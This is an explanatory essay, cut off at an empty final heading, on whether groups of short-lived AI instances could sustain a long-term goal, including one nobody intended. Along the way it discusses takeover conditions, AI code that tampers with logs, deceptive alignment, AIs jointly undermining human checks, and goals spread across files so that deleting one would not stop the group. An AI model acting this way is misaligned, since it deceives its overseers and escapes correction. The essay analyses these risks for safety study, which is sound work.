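# Can many short-lived AI instances together pursue a long-term goal that none could pursue alone?

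## Why long-term coherence is thought to matter, and what a group might change

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them, and those people can no longer stop or correct them. Takeover is the extreme case, where AI systems end up with the power that humans hold now. An AI that sought this on purpose would have to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Many researchers think it would also have to pursue those goals over long periods, because taking power from a society that resists would require many steps over weeks or years. An AI that loses track of its plan within hours, or doesn't care what happens next year, seems unlikely to take over.

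Today's language models run as instances, each a running copy of the model that starts from a set of instructions, works by writing text and using software tools, and then ends. An instance's knowledge of its job is in its context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. When a long job fills the context, the surrounding software has to drop older material, summarize it or start a fresh instance, and any of these can lose details. The instance may then redo a finished step, contradict an earlier decision or drift into a side problem. Researchers use "coherence" to mean keeping one's actions directed at the same goal over many steps, without drifting or contradicting oneself.

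But developers run many instances at once, and instances can leave one another files and messages. Human organisations get round the same limit in roughly this way. A tax office can pursue one debtor for twenty years with clerks who each stay for three. AI instances that are each reliable only briefly could perhaps pursue a long-term goal like this, even one that nobody wanted them to have.

### Two things "short-horizon" can mean

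"Short-horizon" can describe an AI's skill or its aims. The ability horizon is the length of task an instance can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The concern horizon is how far into the future outcomes can lie and still matter to the instance's choices, whether or not it has feelings about them.

Suppose a firm wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, a job that would take a good engineer three weeks. One AI instance makes every choice with the aim that the firm will have accurate records ten years from now, but it loses track after a day's worth of work, so it converts some tables twice and skips others. Its concern horizon is ten years and its ability horizon is a day. A second instance can carry out the whole migration without error, but its choices depend on nothing beyond the moment the final test passes.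 If hiding a corrupted record gets the test to pass sooner, it will hide the record, even if the problem will surface next spring. Its ability horizon is at least three weeks, and its concern horizon ends when the test passes.

A group could plausibly help the instance that loses track. If the migration is split into day-long pieces and the instances keep good notes, the notes hold what each instance loses. But dividing the work doesn't make an indifferent instance care what happens next spring. A group of such instances might still work towards a distant outcome, but something other than its members' concern would have to direct it there, such as a written plan that each instance follows because following it is the day's task.

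### The argument that takeover needs a long-term goal

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed conditions an AI would have to meet to seek takeover rationally, that is, to choose a plan partly because it predicts that the plan leads to takeover. The AI must be able to make plans and must act on them. It must be coherent enough to see them through, and Carlsmith notes that people often fail at this too, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. It must search widely enough to find takeover as an option, and its motivations must concern outcomes in the world. Its incentives must also, on balance, favour the attempt, given its chance of success, how bad failure would be and what it could get by behaving well.

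One of these conditions is what Carlsmith calls an adequate temporal horizon, which means the AI must care about consequences far enough in the future that it has time to take over and then use its power to bring them about. An AI that only wants to deliver a coffee within five minutes gains nothing by attempting a takeover that would take longer. Carlsmith gives no figure for "adequate" because it depends on how fast a takeover could happen, but he expects many plans to require a good deal of patience. He also finds the case that AIs will meet this condition hazier than the rest. Developers will want systems that work towards results over long periods, such as a year's profit, so the systems' motivations will have to extend about that far, but not necessarily further.

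Carlsmith lists coherent execution and temporal horizon as separate conditions, which match the ability horizon and the concern horizon respectively. He writes the list for a single system, but in a group, different instances could meet different conditions. One could plan, others could execute, and possibly only a few would need to care about the distant result.

Two years earlier the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued that the time condition was a reason for optimism. They called a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a won game of chess. A strategy for a company or a country is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman assumed, for argument's sake, that AI would far outperform humans in many fields and that some AIs might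 have long-term goals at odds with ours. They doubted that such AIs would win, because their opponents would be humans equipped with powerful short-term AIs. Their test case was a contest between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and a firm made up of AIs alone.

The main support for this was a claim about diminishing returns. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones for days or weeks ahead, but beyond that every forecast falls back to the seasonal average, however much computing power is used. Barak and Edelman thought that business and politics behave similarly, so great intelligence would improve engineering skill but add little strategic foresight. As evidence they cited Swedish army entrance tests, on which future chief executives and politicians scored lower than future doctors and other professionals whose decisions play out over the medium term. They added that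 checking an answer is easier than finding one, and that short-term goals suit training, which needs something to grade. They concluded that machines with only short-term goals could be dangerous in other ways but could not have the goal of taking over.

Parts of this argument are weak. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the weather is a poor model for resources and technology, which keep accumulating instead of settling back to an average. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought almost nothing followed from the test scores, since experience and imperfect selection also affect who runs a company.

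Christiano's larger reply was about where long-term goals come from. He agreed that AI's advantage would be in short, well-scoped decisions, and that deliberately building narrow systems could postpone the danger. But he said Barak and Edelman had assumed that an AI would have long-term goals only if somebody wanted a long-term planner, and he described two ways in which training on short tasks could produce such goals anyway.

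One way an AI might acquire long-term goals begins with grading by results. A firm trains an AI to write code by running the code and grading what happens in the next hour. This rewards good code, but also code that tampers with the logs or buries complaints. Weeks later, someone discovers the tampering, labels those cases as failures and trains the AI on them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people catch later. In the second case, its choices depend on events weeks away, although the firm only wanted an hour's work. Christiano imagined a population in which 95% of AIs have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. In his scenario, the 95% cheat when they can gain from it quickly, the corrections remove them, and the 5% remain.

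The other route is deceptive alignment. An AI that happens to have a long-term goal has a reason to score well in training, because a good score keeps training from altering that goal. A very wide range of long-term goals would lead to this behaviour, but essentially the only short-term goal that would is scoring well. Christiano considered it a messy empirical question which kind of goal training produces.

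A participant in the same discussion answered that firms would notice tampering because it would harm them, much as a dishonest employee would. Christiano also expected firms to notice, but he worried that the quick fix, more training on the cases already caught, would look like a solution. He put the chance of a significant tampering problem under roughly current methods at 40%, which he called a wild guess.

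If Christiano is right, an AI that can only do short tasks, and was trained only on short tasks, may still care about the distant future. He also raised the possibility that many AIs, each on its own brief task, could all find it useful to undermine human checks even if none of them had a long-term goal. The AIs that people rely on to catch them could join in. He did not claim that these AIs would be pursuing a common goal.

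### How long a task single models can complete

The usual yardstick for the ability horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the human time t. In simplified form:

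log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Requiring 80% success gives a shorter horizon from the same curve. The horizon measures difficulty, not running time, because agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

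Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons were doubling roughly every seven months. By March 2026, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval was so wide because METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to tell models apart. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace held, in about 20 months models could finish tasks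 that take a person a working year.

The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A tenfold increase in the horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

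These results come from tasks with answers that a program can check, and models do worse on messier work. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR also asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers, who found none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The widest gap comes from Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, who used figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. He estimated horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. "Reliable only briefly" therefore describes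 a single instance in late 2026 quite well on messy work, but much less well on work that a program can check.

METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. A thousand-hour task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Adding AI instances helps with the maths problems, but it helps with the debugging only if each instance can pass on what it learned.

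### The "hot mess" finding

In 2026, a team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concluded from a study of model errors that even an instance that can work for a week may fail in a way that makes steady pursuit of a bad goal unlikely. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into bias, the mistake it makes every time, and variance, the scatter from one run to the next. They defined incoherence as variance divided by total error. Incoherence rose as models reasoned and acted for longer, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The team expected future failures to look more like industrial accidents than determined scheming, and they called an AI that fails in this scattered way a "hot mess".

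The incoherence score is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. For example, an older model might have a total error of 40, with 30 from bias and 10 from variance, and a newer one a total error of 10, with 4 from bias and 6 from variance. Both kinds of error have shrunk, but incoherence has risen from 25% to 60%.

Critics on the forum LessWrong object mostly to the word "coherence". One proposed separating relative coherence, how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could, from absolute coherence, the ability to combine many actions towards something large. Google is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had ten employees, but it can do vastly more. Another commenter pointed out that absolute coherence is what AI companies are trying hardest to build, and the lengthening time horizons that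 METR measures suggest that they are succeeding. This objection seems right as far as danger is concerned. The Anthropic result is decent evidence about the pattern of individual failures but little evidence about whether an AI could see a long project through. Voting between instances can also remove scattered errors.

### What a group might change

Google is a group, and Barak and Edelman's essay begins to make a case about groups. They mention cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each store almost nothing and follow one fixed rule. With enough cells, these grids can simulate any computer. Past that point, the limit is the resources of the whole grid rather than the simplicity of each cell. Barak and Edelman used the comparison to explain why humanity's achievements never depended on the brilliance of individuals. Applied to short-lived AI instances, it works against their conclusion,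 since the instances together need not have the same limits as each one. The comparison is incomplete, however, because a cellular automaton computes something useful only if someone supplies the right starting pattern.

They wrote that an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. By this definition, too, a thousand instances could together have a long-term goal even if each one, examined alone, had only a short-term goal.

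Whether this could happen outside a thought experiment depends first on whether a group can pursue a long-term goal when later steps rely on what earlier members learned and those members are gone. If it can, the next question is whose goal it would be. It might be the goal of whoever assigns the work, a goal that every member holds, or one that no member holds and that persists only in their shared files. Another question is how such a group would arise. Operators might build it, or instances might form it themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It also matters whether the group would grow slowly enough for people to notice.

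## How dividing and checking work overcomes individual unreliability

Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps, each building on the last, and an AI instance gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Researchers call this compounding error. The chance of a flawless run falls below one half at just 69 steps. A group of instances that pursued a goal for months would have to overcome this problem.

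If three instances do each step separately and the answer given by at least two of them is accepted, a step fails only if two or more are wrong. With a 1% error rate per instance, this happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about once in 3,400 steps. The chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 0.004% with one instance per step to about 74% with three and about 99% with five.

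| Instances voting on each step | How often a step fails | Chance that 1,000 steps all succeed | Chance that 1,000,000 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 74% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 99.999% | 99% |

A task a thousand times longer needs only about four more voters, provided the instances vote after every step. If three instances each did all 1,000 steps and compared only their final results, all three would almost certainly be wrong.

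All of these figures assume that instances make their mistakes independently of one another. Most of the trouble with voting comes from that assumption.

### How single agents depart from the simple model

The formula for one instance, p^t for t steps at accuracy p, also rests on two assumptions that aren't quite true. As *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) explains, it assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the model never corrects itself.

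An agent's accuracy tends to fall during a run. In the long runs that *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses, agents got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, Qwen3 30B finished 22% of the long tasks, but would have been expected to finish about 33% if its errors had been independent. This is probably because an agent that makes a wrong tool call or misunderstands the problem keeps building on the mistake.

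Recovering from errors makes a long run more likely to succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes a simple model in which an error contaminates the work, and the agent either repairs it or the run fails. Long-run survival in that model depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs errors, but agents rarely caught their own mistakes in the 2,518 recorded runs that the paper cites. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs. The arithmetic above is therefore a baseline. Still, it suggests that a fresh instance might help, because it can check the work and doesn't inherit the previous instance's confusion.

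### Von Neumann's threshold

The idea of building something reliable from unreliable parts is older than AI. The mathematician John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956) studies computing machines whose components fail at random. One of its examples is a memory unit with a small chance of flipping its content on each cycle. After enough cycles, the content is as likely to be wrong as right, so the stored information is lost.

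His remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs into a component that reports the majority. This component is itself unreliable and gives the wrong output with probability ε. If each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, independently, then its output is wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The term 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three inputs are wrong. If the machine repeats this step many times and ε is below 1/6, the error settles at a low level, close to ε when ε is small. Components that fail 8% of the time give a long-run error of about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rises to one half wherever it starts, and the output carries no information. A reliable machine is therefore possible only if its parts fail less than one time in six.

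The figure of 1/6 applies to the most favourable arrangement. Von Neumann's full construction, which works for any circuit, needed components that failed less than 0.73% of the time, though he noted that more copying could relax this limit. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives the exact threshold for formulas built from components with any odd number of inputs.

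The other problem was the number of parts. If the circuit is tripled at every level, the number of parts triples with each extra step of depth, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about as many parts as there are electrons in the universe. Von Neumann's second method sent each signal along a bundle of thousands of wires and cleaned up the bundle after every operation. He estimated that a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 wires in each bundle to run eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical for the hardware of the day. But 25% more wires would have made the machine about 1,600 times more reliable, the same steep gain from redundancy as in the table.

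Voting is easier to make reliable with AI instances than with von Neumann's components, because ordinary software can count the votes and almost never miscounts, whereas his vote counters were as faulty as everything else. The 1/6 threshold therefore no longer applies, and the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. But errors must still be independent, as they had to be for von Neumann. His design shuffled the wires in each bundle for this reason, and he warned that without the shuffling a machine might hold on to its mistakes and repeat them.

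### MAKER and the million-step puzzle

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the same approach to language models. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. Leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks (at most 63 moves), but their success rate collapsed with more.

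MAKER first divides the task into single moves, the smallest possible pieces, and gives each one to a fresh instance. The instance receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position, then ends. The next instance receives that result but not the reasoning behind it.

Several instances work on the same move, and MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. It discards very long answers and answers in the wrong format before counting, because early tests showed that these often came from an instance whose reasoning had gone wrong. Replacing them takes little compute when an answer covers only one move.

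The success formula assumes the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. Let p be the chance that a vote is right. For each sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first contains k more right votes than wrong ones and the second contains k fewer, so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), and the chance of getting all s steps right is

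P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

At p = 0.99 and k = 2, MAKER would get all 1,000 steps right about 90% of the time, using a little over two votes per step on average. A fixed panel of three would use more votes and succeed only 74% of the time. MAKER does better because it uses extra votes only where instances disagree.

The formula also gives the lead k needed for a task of any length s. For a 90% chance of success at p = 0.99, k must be 2 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 5 for a billion, growing with the logarithm of s. The total number of model calls is roughly s × k/(2p − 1), so it grows as s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps. The method depends heavily on keeping the pieces small. If each instance did 1,000 steps at a time, only about one attempt in 23,000 would match either the right answer or its closest rival, so the instances would almost never produce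 enough matching answers to decide the vote.

For the main test, Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, because it had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models they compared, and they set k at 3. MAKER made every move correctly. Most moves were decided within the first few votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it, both instances mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

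This is good evidence that a group can finish a task far beyond what any member could do alone. No instance made more than one move or needed to remember anything. But the researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, the work of coming up with a plan.

They also suggest that tiny steps could make AI safer, since each instance sees little, can affect little and has less chance to collude with others. That seems right if the danger is a misaligned instance, but small steps help much less if the plan itself is harmful, because an instance can move one disk without knowing what the moves are for.

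### When the usual answer is wrong

Voting selects the most common answer, which is not always the right one. Suppose that on some step instances give the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Voting then makes the group less likely to be right than a single instance, and requiring a larger lead makes this worse. The right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it is ten.

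Pushkin and Abbé (2026) showed this happening in *LEAD*. They tried step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces on a line of squares must swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave the models a winning strategy, as Meyerson and colleagues had done. With OpenAI's o4-mini, voting solved the puzzle 76% of the time at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and never at n = 13, which takes only 195 moves.

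o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually because it left one piece out of a long row of identical pieces when it wrote down the new position. Adding votes cannot fix such errors. At the largest sizes, even unanimous panels were often wrong, so Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the panel to 70 votes before they could trust agreement.

When votes on a move disagreed, the system had instances predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, then pooled their predictions. With o4-mini, this solved the puzzle 76% of the time at n = 13, using nearly five times as much computation as voting alone. On the hardest move of one puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that move and every time when it started two moves earlier.

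Cutting the work into the smallest pieces prevents confusion, but it also removes the context that would let an instance notice that something has gone wrong. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models made mistakes on largely different moves, which suggests that a group drawn from several models might do better than a group of copies of one model.

### Errors that instances share

Correlated errors, which many instances make together because they share a model, a prompt or a source, limit what voting can do. If all the instances are wrong together on 0.1% of steps, their chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is at most 0.999^1000, or about 37%, however many of them vote. To have a 90% chance of completing a million steps correctly, they would need to make fewer than about one shared error in ten million steps.

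There is a standard way to express how much correlation costs. If ρ is the correlation between two instances' errors, 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the instances always fail together, then N instances are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number can never rise above 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a proof for majority voting, with the example that at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand voters are worth about ten.

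Measured correlations between copies of one model are much higher than 0.1. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30 on maths, science and general-knowledge questions. The correlation between copies ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78, making 30 copies equivalent to an estimated 1.1 to 1.5 independent instances. Voting gained almost nothing because it converged on whatever answer the model usually gave. Making answers more random didn't help either in the one model where this was tried, because the extra variety was spread over wrong answers.

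*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a similar result for models that grade other models' answers. Ten repeated judgments by the same model were worth between one and two independent ones. For the model with the most correlated judgments, going from ten judgments to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent judgments from 1.116 to 1.123.

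Mixing models helps, but the benefit is limited because different models often make the same mistakes. On estimation problems, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts the error correlation at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

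Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate pairs gave the same wrong answer more often.

These numbers should be interpreted with care because most of them come from tests that mix easy and hard questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that the correlation between copies of one model mainly reflects how much difficulty varies from question to question. It can be high on an exam and low in a long series of equally easy steps, such as MAKER's puzzle. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. At around one error per 1,000 moves, each run would have had about ten errors, and most of them would have coincided if the correlation had been 0.78. The full million-move run did show some overlap, with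 more moves than expected starting with two wrong votes. Discarding suspect answers removed part of this overlap.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also used small models, most of which had to answer before reasoning. The two that reasoned first had a lower correlation, 0.66 against 0.81, and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from teams of 30.

Real work probably lies somewhere between the exam and the puzzle. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) looked at 30 coding agents on the same 55 real software tasks. On 42% of the tasks, at least half the agents failed, so a simple vote would have failed too, and on at least one task all 30 failed.

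### Checking without a vote

A group can do much better when it has a reliable way to recognise a right answer, because then only one instance has to be right. If each instance is independently right with probability p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N. On Fortuna and Bertalanič's school maths problems, a single instance was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54% of the time. Voting achieved almost none of that gain. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

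Compilers and test suites can check software, and similar checkers exist in other fields where solutions are easy to try. These checkers make shared errors less damaging, because a test can identify a correct solution even if only one instance finds it. They don't help when every instance fails or when the test itself is wrong.

Letting instances read and revise one another's answers is a weaker substitute. In the same experiments it raised accuracy on the school maths problems by about 26 points, but one partner helped as much as 29. Fortuna and Bertalanič think much of the gain came simply from the chance to reason before answering again. Larger groups sometimes did slightly worse, which would be consistent with members adopting a wrong answer that several others shared.

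### Steps that nobody can list in advance

MAKER also works only if someone has split the task into steps beforehand, each step has a right answer, and instances that find it write it in the same form so that their votes match. The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but say they were testing whether models can carry out long chains of steps, and that a puzzle with a known solution makes every mistake visible.

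An open-ended goal may meet none of the conditions. If the task is to raise a firm's market share over five years, one instance might propose cutting prices as the next step, another hiring salespeople, and a third buying a competitor. No answer repeats, so none gets more votes than the others, and nobody can measure p because there is no answer key. Another instance could judge whether two proposals are equivalent, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest for answers that don't match exactly, but it would make errors too.

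In a later version of the system, instances also choose the steps. Some propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. With gpt-4.1-mini, this system scored 100% on multiplying five-digit numbers and about 95% on six-digit numbers. This is a step towards planning, but multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways of splitting it up.

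*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of a general principle, that splitting a task and cross-checking the pieces can stop errors from growing with the number of steps, though it notes that MAKER fits its theory only loosely. *InfiAgent* (2026), which describes a rival system, considers MAKER's use in open-ended research limited. Even if it is, a five-year project contains thousands of small jobs with checkable results, such as paying an invoice or writing a function to a specification, and groups of agents can do these very reliably. Most projects also survive some mistakes, so they don't need a million perfect steps. Reliability on small jobs doesn't establish how well groups of agents manage whole projects in practice.

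Voting is least effective at preventing mistakes in choosing a direction. In MAKER, the strategy never changes, and the state of the work fits in three short lists of numbers. In a long project, somebody has to revise the plan as circumstances change, and if the group does this itself, its members can get the revision wrong together.

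## How an objective survives when every member is replaced

MAKER's instances could each end after a single move because the plan never changed and there was little to pass on. In a project that lasts for years, the record grows too long for anyone to read in full, and people leave who remember why the work began. Even so, human organisations often keep pursuing the same objective. Social scientists' explanations for this apply fairly well, though not completely, to AI instances.

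### Offices, routines and memory

The sociologist Max Weber described modern administration as a system of offices in a passage reprinted in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (Hurst, 2019). Each office has fixed duties, limited powers and a place in a hierarchy, which belong to the post, not the person who holds it. Officials work from written files and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. When one holder leaves, another takes over the same duties, and Weber observed that an office tends to continue even after its original job is done. In many older empires, by contrast, rulers gave important tasks to companions and court servants, whose powers were vague and lasted only as long as the task.

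Developers can give AI instances defined roles, much like those of Weber's officials. A prompt might make an instance the reviewer of a software project, with access to a test server and the authority to reject code. When that instance ends, a new one gets the same prompt, passwords and files. If AI instances ran the tax office that pursues a debtor for twenty years, the prompt would contain the clerk's job description and the debtor's file would contain the history of the case.

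But files don't hold everything an organisation knows. In *Skills* and the chapter after it, Nelson and Winter (1982) argued that much of any skill is tacit, meaning that the person who has it can't fully explain it. Someone could memorise the instructions for landing a plane and still be unable to land one. A firm's equivalent of a skill is a routine, a regular pattern of work that several people carry out together. Each person knows their own job and recognises the signals to do it, such as a half-built car arriving at their place on the assembly line, but nobody has to understand the whole process. A firm retains a routine mainly by carrying it out. Manuals, message boards and files help, but Nelson and Winter thought no written account of a firm's methods could be complete.

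When an engineer retires, the firm loses her general skill at engineering, but an AI instance's general skill survives in the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that every new instance shares. What the instance learned on the job is much easier to lose. If it discovered that the billing server fails at the end of each month, that knowledge disappears unless the instance writes it down or the developer trains the model on it. Some of what it learned may be as hard to write down as the knack of landing a plane.

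Nelson and Winter also noted that a routine lasts only if the firm keeps imposing it on new people, by choosing suitable recruits, training them and monitoring their work. For AI instances, reading the prompt and files at the start takes the place of training, and other instances can do the monitoring. Nelson and Winter also called a routine a truce, because it keeps conflicts between members within predictable limits. Whether selfish, short-lived members would keep such a truce depends on what they care about.

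Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* explains that in 1991 the management researchers James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson found an organisation's memory spread across individuals, shared language and assumptions, procedures, and the roles that determine who deals with whom. Outsiders, such as former employees and government bodies, hold some of it too. An organisation can therefore lose a person or a filing cabinet without losing its objective. An AI group's objective could likewise be spread across a goal file, role prompts, code comments, scheduled jobs and messages to other systems. The work might then continue even if someone trying to stop the group deleted the goal file. Spread-out memory also has a drawback, because members may keep giving an old answer out of habit after the situation has changed.

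Some experimental evidence suggests that a shared record can provide this kind of continuity. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes AiScientist, a system in which an orchestrator assigns machine-learning research tasks to specialist instances. When the orchestrator calls on a specialist again, a new instance reads what earlier instances in that role tried, what failed and what they left unresolved. In one competition task, the system ran 74 experiments over 23 hours and raised its score from 0.903 to 0.982, where 1 is perfect.

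Chen and colleagues then removed the system of shared files. The average score on a test of reproducing published research fell by 6.41 points, and the share of competition tasks on which the system earned a medal fell by 31.82 percentage points. The losses were larger in later rounds, when instances had to improve on earlier work, than in getting a first version to run. These projects lasted a day at most, so they are weak evidence about projects that last years, but the pattern is what one would expect if the files were what let each instance continue the work of earlier ones.

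### When a group has a goal of its own

A library can keep records for centuries without trying to achieve anything with them. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an agent must represent how things are, have motivations that specify how things should be, and be able to act when the two don't match. A tax office qualifies because its file shows an unpaid debt, the law requires payment, and the office sends letters and then bailiffs. A group of AI instances could qualify if one file described the current situation, another described the objective, and the members acted on the difference.

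List and Pettit also argued that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives the example of three judges deciding whether a convicted person should have a retrial. The judges must order a retrial if the original court used inadmissible evidence or if the confession was forced.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
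|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge's views are consistent, yet majority votes reject both grounds for a retrial and still favor a retrial. This is called the discursive dilemma, and the court has to choose how to resolve it. If the judges vote directly on the retrial, the court grants it without a reason that the court accepts. If they vote on the two grounds and let those votes decide the outcome, the court refuses a retrial that two of its three members support. A judge can hold any of four consistent sets of views. If each set is equally likely and the judges' views are independent, the dilemma arises in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%.

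In an earlier paper, List and Pettit proved that no voting method avoids the problem. A method can't accept every consistent combination of members' views, count all members equally, treat every proposition in the same way and still always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. To stay consistent, a group has to relax one of the other requirements. It might settle the grounds first and accept whatever follows from them, but then it will sometimes act on a conclusion that most of its members reject, and in that sense it can have a mind of its own.

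Researchers disagree about how often real groups are like this. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) argue that List and Pettit's conditions don't naturally describe how groups form their attitudes, and they look instead at how members deliberate. Judges who talk before they vote may change their minds, which may prevent the inconsistency. Copies of one AI model should also face the dilemma less often than human judges, because they tend to vote alike and three identical votes can't produce it.

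But a shared record could have a similar effect without any vote. Suppose that in March an instance records that a firm's service must never go offline. In June another notes that a planned security update would interrupt the service for an hour. In September a third reads both notes and cancels the update. Neither of the first two considered cancelling it, and either might have objected if asked. So instances could together adopt a course that none of them would have chosen alone. To pursue a long-term goal, they would also need something in the record that kept pushing later decisions in the same direction.

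### Ten minutes each

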